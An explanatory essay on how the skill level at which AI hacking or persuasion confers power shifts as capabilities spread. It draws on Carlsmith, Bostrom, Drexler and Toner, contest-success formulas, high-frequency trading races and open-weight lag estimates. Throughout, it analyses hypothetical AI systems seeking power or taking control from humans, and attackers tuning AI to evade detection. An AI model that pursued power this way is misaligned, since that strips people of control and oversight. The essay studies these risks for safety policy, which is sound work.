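# Why the level of AI capability that confers power shifts as AI spreads through society

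## When does a skill give an AI system power?

A power-conferring skill is one that, at a high enough level, lets the people or machines that have it get their way against opposition. Researchers who study the risks of AI count hacking, persuasion, military and political strategy, and scientific research that can produce weapons among these skills. Some proposals for preventing AI systems from taking control from humans would withhold such skills from the systems, or guard the systems that have them. How much power a skill confers depends partly on how well its targets can defend themselves and how many others have it. Both change as AI spreads through society, so the level at which a skill becomes dangerous may change as well.

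Software security is the clearest example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Someone with sole access to such a model who wanted to do harm could have broken into a great many computers. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software,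 so that they could find and fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

If every software maker had a model just as good and ran it over each program before release, the original model would lose none of its ability. But its holder would find far fewer ways in, because the makers would already have closed many, perhaps most, of the holes it could find. Some would probably remain, since equally good models may find different flaws. The security firm Echo had three leading models from rival developers audit the same three open-source packages, and they agreed on only one of 121 potential flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. The figure is rough, because each model ran only once and Echo confirmed few of the findings. Still, a defender whose model is as good as the attacker's on average could miss a flaw that the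 attacker's model finds.

Finding a software flaw gives an intruder more power if the flaw has not yet been repaired. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave nine models the source code of old programs containing 21 publicly known flaws, with the repairs left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the flaws, and the later Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may be memory, since newer models could recall many of the older flaws without seeing the code. On the nine flaws that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Even a model that found all 21 would give its user no way into a computer whose owner had installed the repairs. The same runs also turned up 316 other flaws. The programs' maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining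 127. An intruder could expect much more from those 127 than from the original 21, although the same skill found both.

### Advanced capability "in today's world"

Many discussions of this subject start from the definition of "advanced capability" in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making body Open Philanthropy. The report examines the argument that by 2070 people may build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. By power, Carlsmith means roughly anything that is useful to many different agents in their surroundings, almost whatever their goals are. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would bring them, and have advanced capability. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans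 on some set of tasks which, when performed at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world".

Carlsmith's examples of such tasks are scientific research, engineering, hacking, social persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as they automate the tasks almost completely. He deliberately sets this threshold below "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" to include every system whose attempts at power would be worth taking seriously, even if it also includes some that would pose little threat. In a footnote he adds that he hasn't heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts one exists.

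Carlsmith's definition uses the best humans to set the level of performance and the world of 2021 to determine which tasks count. It does not compare a system with other AI systems. Carlsmith acknowledges that the second standard is imprecise, because what kind of performance yields what kind of power "can shift dramatically as the social and technological landscape changes". He tolerates the imprecision, which seems reasonable because he only needs to pick out a class of systems worth worrying about, and the rest of his argument does not depend heavily on where exactly the class begins. The imprecision is a bigger problem for someone who wants to forbid a skill above a certain level, because that rule depends on the exact level.

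Comparing an AI system with the best human on one task can also mislead, because it leaves out how many times the system can repeat the task. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Read strictly, that falls just short of outperforming the best. But Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws within a few weeks, mostly without human steering, and no single expert works at that volume.

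Later in the report, Carlsmith fills a gap in the definition by arguing that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets. He expects the opposition to differ considerably from that of 2021, because people will probably have better ways to detect and resist bad behaviour by AI systems, including tools built with AI. For example, a system may be skilled at hacking in some absolute sense, but its success depends on the defences of its own time. Similarly, he argues that a system that far outperforms the best individual worker may still not outperform the best organisation equipped with the best technology, which may include AI systems that follow instructions.

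Absolute capability still matters, because a system far enough ahead of everything around it may face no effective opposition. Even if AI systems balance one another's power, people could lose out to many competing systems, just as they could to a single one.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Carlsmith cites an earlier treatment of the same point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer and futurist K. Eric Drexler. Drexler was objecting to the term "cognitive superpowers", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for six abilities an advanced AI might have: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom first says that a system has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at one of these tasks, which sounds like a description of its skill. Eleven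 pages later, he makes the definition relative. An agent has a superpower only if its capabilities in that area substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any given time.

Drexler therefore distinguishes a *supercapability*, an ability that is enormous by present standards, from a *superpower*, a supercapability that nobody else comes close to matching. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities more or less by definition, but it brings superpowers only if such a gap opens up, which may not happen. In one scenario Drexler gives, a developer applies AI to AI research, its progress accelerates, and the runner-up falls so far behind that the leader can shape what happens in the world.

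Drexler's next chapter describes the opposite situation, in which people have used superintelligent-level tools to build defences before any hostile system of that level appears. They have had teams of designers invent attacks and ways to block them, installed security systems before they were needed, and monitored the physical resources of actors they do not trust. In a world prepared like this, he writes, "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers".

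The distinction between the two words seems hard to dispute. The prepared world is easier to dispute, because it depends on defenders getting the tools first and using them without interference. Drexler himself offers it as an abstract sketch that raises more questions than he can explore. Adopting Bostrom's standard also has a drawback, because exceeding the rest of civilisation combined is an extreme requirement. A system could fall far short of it and still be able to shut down every hospital network in a country. Anyone deciding what to restrict has to consider these lesser degrees of power too.

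A skill can also stop giving its holders an advantage and still do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should release AI models for anyone to download, draws a parallel with low-cost drones in Ukraine. The initial advantage eroded once both sides had adopted them, and cheap attacks then began to force expensive countermeasures on both sides. The study concludes more generally that the gap between privileged and ordinary users of a technology can narrow while the total risk rises. A hacking tool that everyone has might give each holder little power and still do a great deal of damage.

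### The proposal to limit capabilities

If skill is part of what makes a system dangerous, one response is to build systems without it. Most research on keeping AI systems from seeking power tries to control what they aim at, and Carlsmith discusses controlling their capabilities as a complement. A less capable system is easier to predict and correct. It would also have a harder time getting and keeping power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they allow it.

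The main version of the idea is to use specialised systems, since automating many kinds of work does not require one system that can do all of them. Carlsmith imagines a system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. Such a system seems much less dangerous than one with all of these skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised tools also often do their job better, as the best cameras take better pictures than phones do.

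Carlsmith also acknowledges that general systems adapt better when the task changes, and that one of them can be cheaper to make and run than a dozen narrow ones. A set of narrow systems that work together smoothly may amount to a general one. Even a narrow system can be dangerous by itself. For example, one that can only break into computers and copy itself could spread very far.

The way developers build AI systems may also work against specialisation. In 2021 Carlsmith pointed to GPT-3, a language model first trained broadly on text and then adapted to particular tasks, as a sign that the available techniques might push towards generality. Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, supports his view, since Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. A developer that wanted the coding ability without the hacking ability would have had to find a way to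 separate them, whereas Anthropic limited who could use the model.

A narrow system must also stay narrow, which Carlsmith calls preventing problematic improvements. In his example, a man named Bob becomes more likely to consider robbing bank accounts electronically once he learns how to hack into them. An AI system that learns a new skill during use likewise gains options it lacked when its developers tested it. Developers can reduce this danger by freezing the internal numerical values that determine how the system responds. But customers may want systems that remember and learn from earlier work, in which case developers have to predict what those systems will learn.

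Both measures conflict with developers' strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable. Carlsmith warns that any safety strategy that depends on limiting capability risks becoming obsolete as leading systems advance. Such a strategy might still help, because developers could use modest systems they have kept safe to work out better methods for the stronger systems that follow. Carlsmith is cautious about this too, since the modest systems might not produce an adequate plan, and developers might then build stronger ones to ask for a better one.

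### Two thresholds, and two kinds of spread

A proposal to limit AI capabilities needs a threshold, which can mean two things. The *power threshold* is the level of a skill at which its holder gains a stated degree of power in given surroundings. It is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone has measured it, but it has no value until someone specifies the surroundings and the degree of power. For example, breaking into a small clinic's records takes much less hacking skill than breaking into a central bank's. The *restriction threshold* is the level at which a company's policy or a law requires a developer to withhold or guard the skill. People choose this level using the evidence they have at the time, so it may lag behind the facts.

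Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows why the two need separate names. In April 2026 the company kept the model from general release. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access through which qualifying security professionals could apply to use its most capable models, with fewer of the automated filters that block dangerous requests. This loosening doesn't show that the power threshold had risen, because in April Anthropic had tied wider release to progress on safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs. Better safeguards can justify wider release even if the world's software is as easy to break into as before.

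The spread of a skill, or its *diffusion*, also has two parts, access and use. A software maker has access once it can run a model that finds flaws, but it is safer only after it has run the model, checked the results, written the repairs and got its customers to install them. When Anthropic published the technical details of Mythos Preview's discoveries, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists what an organisation needs to use a model well once it has access: computing power, data, people and working routines. Some organisations have plenty of all four. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A town hospital with a subscription to the same model might fix none. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a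 study of organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, argues that an attacker who invests money gains the advantage over a defender who invests none.

Attackers can take up a widely used skill as well as defenders, so wide use alone does not determine which side gains. Security scholars call the relative advantage between the two sides the offence-defence balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI may shift this balance in ways that are hard to predict, since a tool that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how AI capabilities reach cheaper models, says that its method can help show whether knowledge of hacking will reach such models, but cannot by itself show whether attackers or defenders will gain when it does.

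So the power threshold for a skill may rise as defenders use it, or fall if attackers adopt it faster. A restriction threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. Does it have to change whenever the power threshold does?

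## How the threshold depends on what others can do

The answer depends partly on how the power threshold moves when the opposition becomes more capable. Economists have formulas for this from studying contests, such as wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying, in which each side spends effort to win something at the other's expense. A *contest success function* converts both sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to the function that relates a factory's inputs to its output, except that the other side's effort lowers your chance of winning.

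For AI, skill level can take the place of effort. Below, A is the skill level of an attacker, a human or machine trying to get its way against opposition, and D is the opposition's ability to stop it. The power threshold, T, is the lowest A that gives the attacker a chosen probability q of winning. The numbers have no natural unit and only show how the formulas behave.

### A multiple of the defence

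The most common formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who applied it to the efforts that firms and others make to win favours from government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the ratio form, because the result depends only on the ratio between the two sides:

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Here p is the attacker's chance of winning, and m is a positive number that determines how much an advantage in skill is worth. Equal opponents each win half the time, whatever m is. The attacker's odds of winning are (A/D)^m, so setting p equal to q and solving for A gives the threshold:

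T = D × (q / (1 − q))^(1/m)

To win 90% of the time, the attacker needs odds of nine to one. If m is 2, it must be three times as strong as the defence, because three squared is nine. Against a defence of strength 10, the threshold is 30. If the defence improves to 20, the threshold rises to 60, and an attacker still at 30 wins only 69% of the time. At that rate, an attacker far below the threshold can still be dangerous.

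These figures depend heavily on m:

| m | Skill needed for a 90% chance against a defence of 10 | The same attacker's chance after the defence rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 810 | 86% |
| 1 | 90 | 82% |
| 2 | 30 | 69% |
| 4 | 17 | 36% |

Jia and colleagues describe m as a measure of how noisy the contest is. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and that the better performance wins. When m is close to zero, luck decides nearly everything, so the attacker needs an enormous advantage to be confident of winning, and an improvement in the defence barely reduces its chances. When m is very large, the stronger side wins almost every time, so a narrow lead is enough, though it is easily lost. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an article on contests over several battlefields, recommends the smoother ratio form over the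 winner-takes-all version for modelling investment in cybersecurity, where a side may win part of the prize.

A developer that tests its own model learns something about A but not about m or D. The clearest estimates of m for AI come from board games, where programs can play each other thousands of times. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs on boards of different sizes and compared their strength with the computing power used to train them. Over the middle of the range, a program needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the games. The ratio form gives the same result if m is 1 and computing power stands for effort. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros derive a similar formula for how often one program beats another.

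Board games have fixed rules and equal sides, so it would be rash to apply their value of m to hacking or persuasion. They also have a ceiling on skill, and Jones's programs gained nothing from more computing power once they played perfectly. The ratio form has no such ceiling, so it would give a strong enough attacker a 90% chance of success even against software with no vulnerabilities left.

Another difficulty is that the formula treats the defence as independent of the attacker. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that attackers direct their AI at whatever defence they face. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, they invest in evading detection. If it is good at sorting real alarms from false ones, they flood it with alarms. Bono builds this into a version of Tullock's formula, which can be written in simplified form as:

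p = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × (1 + g))

The chance of a break-in before either side uses AI is b. The attacker's AI multiplies the attacker's strength by h, and the defender's AI multiplies the strength of the defence by 1 + g. If b is 10% and g is 9, the defender's AI alone reduces the chance of a break-in to about 1%. If the attacker also uses AI and doubles its strength, the chance rises to about 2%. If the attacker's AI also halves g, the chance rises to nearly 4%.

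In Bono's model, the attacker also gains more from wearing down a stronger defence, so the defender's spending can encourage the attacker to spend more. If the defence becomes strong enough, the attacker may cut back instead. Bono derives these results from assumptions about how defences erode, not from records of attacks, but they give a reason to doubt that doubling defenders' spending on AI would double the threshold.

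The ratio form also covers contests with more than two sides. Each additional opponent adds a term to the denominator. With m at 2, four opponents at 10 put the threshold at 60, the same as one opponent at 20. So the threshold can rise as a skill spreads to more rivals, even if none of them is better than the first.

People can become likely to lose even when no AI system has an advantage over the others. Suppose people compete for control of something with one equally strong AI system. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If three more equally strong systems join, each competing for itself, the people's chance falls to 20%, the same as each system's. These odds would change if the systems worked together or if some of them helped the people, and the formula doesn't predict whether either will happen.

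### A fixed lead

Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all, however small. In real conflicts, a side that surrenders often keeps something, because the winner has to find and extract the spoils, which costs effort. He proposed a second formula, in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides:

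p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

The letter e is the mathematical constant of about 2.72, and k plays the part that m played before. Solving for the threshold gives:

T = D + ln(q / (1 − q)) / k

The attacker now needs the same lead however strong the defence is. If k is 0.11, a lead of 20 gives it a 90% chance of winning, so a defence of 10 puts the threshold at 30, as in the earlier example. A defence of 20 puts the threshold at 40 instead of 60, and a defence of 100 puts it at 120 instead of 300. If the attacker stays at 30 while the defence rises from 10 to 20, its chance of winning falls to 75%.

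Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on open ground, where both sides are well informed and their weapons keep working. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a winner that gets tired or distracted. The difference form also allows one side to give up and spend nothing in equilibrium, which never happens under the ratio form. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing, which leaves it a 6.7% chance of winning.

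Much of hacking seems to fit Hirshleifer's second description, since networks are full of places to hide and neither side sees everything. But with k at 0.11 and a defence of 10, the formula for that description gives an attacker with no skill a 25% chance of winning, which is absurd for someone who can't use a computer trying to break into a bank. The ratio form correctly gives that attacker no chance, but it also gives a town hospital with no defences no chance against even the weakest intruder.

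The choice between the two forms is partly a choice of units. Jia and colleagues point out that they become the same formula if effort in one of them is measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are such a scale. In Jones's experiments, a program gained about 500 Elo points each time its computing power rose tenfold, so a lead of 150 points corresponded to twice the opponent's computing power. Saying that a program needs a fixed Elo lead is therefore equivalent to saying that it needs a fixed multiple of its opponent's computing power.

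Anyone writing a restriction threshold has to specify what it measures. In a setting like Jones's, a rule that a model must stay 150 points below the defenders' best model would allow it half as much computing power as that model. Whether the threshold is stated in points or in computing power, the permitted level rises as the defenders improve.

A model's success rate on a fixed test can barely rise even as the model gets much stronger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* contrasts a player's underlying strength, which can grow without limit, with the share of games it wins, which cannot exceed 100%. In the ratio form with m = 2, attackers with strengths of 30, 60 and 100 beat a defence of 10 in 90%, 97% and 99% of attempts, so they would look almost equally dangerous on a test with that defence. Against a defence of 20, they succeed in 69%, 90% and 96% of attempts. A test that was adequate when a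 developer wrote it can therefore hide differences that matter once defences have improved.

Ratings for AI systems may also measure how well each system performs on its own rather than how it fares in a conflict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) computes Elo ratings by comparing pairs of systems on tasks they attempted separately, counting the higher scorer on each task as the winner. It fits a straight line between these ratings and the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The ratings are good evidence of which system performs better on the tasks, but they do not show which would prevail if one tried to stop the other.

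### One success among many targets

An attacker that can choose among many targets may need to beat only one of them. If each of n targets holds with chance c, and what happens at one doesn't affect the others, then all of them hold with chance c^n. The attacker's chance of at least one success is:

p = 1 − c^n

With 100 targets that each hold 99% of the time, the attacker has a 63% chance of breaching at least one. If each holds 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to 10%. Small improvements in defences that already seem excellent can therefore make a large difference. But the number of targets matters as much as how well each is defended. With 1,000 targets that each hold 99.9% of the time, the chance is 63% again.

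Combining this formula with the ratio form shows how far the threshold can fall. If there are 100 targets, each with a defence of 10, and m is 2, an attacker needs only about a 2.3% chance against each target to have a 90% chance of getting into at least one. That takes a skill level of about 1.5, whereas a 90% chance against a single chosen target would take 30. Doubling every defence still doubles the threshold, to about 3, because the chance of success depends on the attacker's skill relative to the defence.

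This formula seems especially relevant to AI because a program can repeat an attack using few resources. But it assumes that each attempt uses no resources and that the targets are independent. If 100 organisations run identical software with identical settings, a flaw may let an attacker into all of them or none. In the extreme case, the attacker's chance of success is 1% instead of 63%, but success gives access to all 100. Bono notes a similar problem with attacks on suppliers, such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, where the compromise of one firm spreads automatically to its customers.

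Targets also differ in how well they are defended, which an average can hide. If 99 of the targets each withstand attack 99.99% of the time and the last one does so half the time, the attacker's chance of breaching at least one is slightly above 50%, almost entirely because of the last one. In Bono's account, though, an attacker looks for the best combination of weakness and value, so it may prefer a moderately secure bank to an unprotected office with nothing worth taking. When the bank improves its defences, some of the attacker's effort moves to the next most attractive target. The improvement therefore raises the threshold for robbing that bank but may hardly change the threshold for robbing somebody.

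Defenders can make use of the connections between targets too. Bono considers an organisation with N *attack surfaces*, meaning separate ways in, and a limited capacity to process warning signs. If it handles each surface in isolation, the capacity it has for each one shrinks as the number grows. At the start of the contest, the effect of an extra unit of the attacker's AI relative to an extra unit of the defender's is then proportional to N. If a warning at one surface helps detect attacks at the others, the comparison is proportional to:

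N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

γ (gamma) measures how much a warning helps elsewhere, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With 100 surfaces, the expression equals 100 when γ is 0 but falls to about 9 when γ is only 0.1. When γ is 1, the expression equals 1 for any number of surfaces.

Full sharing cancels the effect of N on how much each side gains from an extra unit of AI, but the chance of a break-in somewhere still grows with the number of surfaces. Bono treats γ as given and leaves out the resources needed to achieve it. Organisations will probably share too little with each other, because the warnings each one contributes help all the others and it gets only part of the benefit.

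An attacker that wants to break into any one hospital needs only one success, but an attacker that wants to shut down every hospital must succeed against all of them. If each of n targets independently has a probability c of stopping the attack, the chance of beating them all is (1 − c)^n. An attacker that beats each of 100 targets 99% of the time would therefore have only a 37% chance of beating all of them. A system well above the threshold for doing serious harm somewhere can still be well below the threshold for taking control of everything.

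*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of an advantage in attack, including the extent of the damage, the power to coerce and the difficulty of the operation. It concludes that defining a single balance between attack and defence is probably neither feasible nor desirable. This is a reason not to read too much into a single value of A or D. For example, a defender who is poor at keeping intruders out may still be very hard to blackmail because it can restore its systems quickly. The formulas are safer when applied to one narrow question at a time, such as the chance of entering a particular network within a month.

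### No effective counter

Sometimes an attacker's main obstacle is the task itself. Someone trying to make a dangerous chemical has to get the reaction to work, and that doesn't get harder when other chemists improve. If nobody can do anything to stop the attempt or reduce its effects, D drops out of the formula and the threshold stays the same.

Jia and colleagues discuss a contest function for games that can end in a draw, which offers a way to combine this case with the others. Nature joins as a third player whose effort never changes, and neither side wins the prize when nature does. Applied to the ratio form, it gives:

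p = A^m / (s + A^m + D^m)

The constant s stands for the difficulty of the task itself. If m is 2, s is 100 and there is no defence, the attacker needs a skill of 30 for a 90% chance of success, whatever anyone else can do. If s is 900 and there is also a defence of 10, the attacker needs about 95 for the same chance. Doubling that defence raises the threshold only to about 108, because most of the difficulty lies in the task. Many real skills probably also involve both kinds of difficulty, so it is useful to know how much comes from opponents.

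The danger can grow even if the threshold stays fixed. If a capability level of 30 is enough today and will still be enough in ten years, everyone who reaches 30 will be as capable of the act as the first person was. Wider access then increases the number of people who can do it without adding anything that stops them.

Even when no counter seems to exist, someone may invent one later, as people have done with vaccines for many diseases, or intervene at an earlier stage, for example by refusing to sell the materials. All these measures count as counters, including those that need none of the skill in question. The figures of 95 and 108 show why improving an existing defence may not move the threshold much.

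### A race that kept getting faster

High-frequency trading provides data on a skill whose value depends on being better than others. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which follow the same index of 500 large American companies. The two prices move together over a minute or an hour, but over a few thousandths of a second one can move before the other. A fast enough trader can then profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one.

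Using exchange records from 2005 to 2011, they simulated a simple trading rule and counted how often such a gap opened, how long it lasted and what it was worth. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A trader who took 50 milliseconds to respond in both years could have traded on most of the gaps in 2005 but almost none in 2011.

The median profit per unit traded stayed near 0.08 index points, except for an increase during the 2008 financial crisis. The number of opportunities rose and fell mostly with price volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year on average. Faster competition had not eliminated the profit. In the published version, they write that the race "continually raises the bar for how fast one has to be" (quoted in Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*).

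Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Budish and colleagues explain the spending with a model in which firms keep joining the race until the cost of speed uses up their expected profits. The firms that pay are all equally fast and equally likely to win. They would all be better off if they could agree to stop paying, but any firm that stopped alone would fall behind.

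Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied the races more directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021). Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so the researchers used all the messages, including failed attempts, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found about one race a minute in each company's shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but they estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

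Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so they were mostly losing to one another. Being among the fastest six let a firm compete but didn't make it likely to win a particular race. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small delays inside the exchange reversed the order. So in the ratio form, m is very large but not infinite.

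These studies support the idea that the level needed for an advantage can rise with the competition, and they count against the idea that when a skill spreads, its gains must spread too. However, Budish and colleagues measured how long opportunities lasted, which is an indirect sign of how fast traders had to be, and they left out gaps too short for a signal to travel between the two cities in time. The London study covers nine weeks, so it shows that wins were concentrated after years of racing, but not whether they had become more or less concentrated. It also measures what the races were worth before the firms paid for their equipment, so the six firms may have won most of the races without becoming rich.

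The races to trade first still cost other investors money, even though no firm could pull ahead of its rivals. Traders who offer to buy and sell at posted prices lose money when someone faster accepts an out-of-date price, so they charge more to cover the expected loss. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

A trading race is simpler than most contests an AI system would face. The exchange handles one message at a time, so somebody always comes first, and the next price movement creates a new prize. In software, defenders can remove the prize by fixing the flaw. A winning trader also gains about £2 and then meets the same rivals again, whereas an AI system that gained control of money or computers could use them in its next contest. The formulas above leave this out because each describes a single contest between rivals of fixed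 strength. If an early lead lets its holder build a larger one, the threshold could move out of everyone else's reach.

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example once per second. A trader who is one millisecond faster would then benefit only when news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, so by the researchers' calculation the advantage would be worth a thousandth of what it was. Traders who saw the same news in time would have to compete on price. The change would remove most of the advantage of speed without slowing any trader down.

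## How quickly a skill reaches rivals and defenders

The contest formulas give the power threshold against opponents of a particular strength. How fast the threshold moves depends on how long those opponents take to acquire a skill that someone else had first. They acquire it partly because training an AI model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

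Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to better chips, which deliver more computation per dollar, and to better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. They combine the two into a single relationship:

p = f(i)

Money spent on computation for training buys better model performance over time. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year, which they call the *performance effect*.

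In one example, a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet train a model with some dangerous ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large company gains the ability first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By the time all three have it, the large company's newest models are far ahead again, so the order of the three hasn't changed.

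So the same technical progress increases the number of possible attackers and strengthens the tools that others could use against them. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to shrink when a skill has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one would hardly be more useful. Near a ceiling, latecomers catch up and the leader has no better model to defend with, although it can still run more copies.

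Training budgets can grow. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Spending on that scale widens the leading developers' lead, as does keeping new algorithms secret. But some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone can then run the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't withdraw the published copies.

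### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner considers what falling costs mean for anyone who wants to restrict a skill. She accepts that advanced models may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that many people who worry about AI safety draw from this, that governments must keep such models away from malicious people indefinitely.

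Her objection depends on what a policy targets. A *frontier target* covers the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. A *fixed-capability target* covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of training the most advanced system keeps rising, so few organisations can do it, and they need clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Export controls on chips may therefore limit who can build frontier systems, but they cannot stop someone from using eight chips in a basement.

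A task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner thinks AI develops the way nuclear technology would have if the amount of uranium needed for a small weapon had kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could have watched large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective every year.

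Rules that target only the most advanced AI systems are easier to enforce. But as the frontier advances, these rules stop covering the abilities of two years ago, some of which may still be dangerous.

Toner would instead use the time before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls the *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Some preparations use AI, such as building the best models' abilities into widely used security software, but many don't, such as stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

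Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while, which delays its end. Toner favours limited delays of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting which abilities are coming, which makes it start earlier. For example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun, although the ability had not fully arrived.

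She also gives three ways her argument may fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, in which case she thinks our chances would be poor. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Or the necessary changes might prove too hard to make in time.

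Toner's argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself. The two cases also differ in timing. A criminal has to wait until a frontier skill becomes available, and defenders can prepare in the meantime. A frontier system that seeks power has the skill as soon as it exists, so there may be no wait. In that case, the time others need to catch up measures how far behind the system its opponents may be.

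### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers estimate the buffer from the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Customers can use a closed model only through a service the developer controls, while anyone can download an open-weight model.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge this, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That threshold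 is generous. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would have given a lag of six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives a newer estimate based on a different index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, on 1 September. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, only 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. The 64-day figure is closer to what Toner means by a buffer, because the 93-day figure measures how out of date the best open-weight model had become and grows by one every day until somebody releases a better one.

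The buffer after a closed model reaches a level of capability ends when the first open-weight model reaches it, however slow the others are. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model first reached its level, but the buffer was shorter than that because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher score, was already available.

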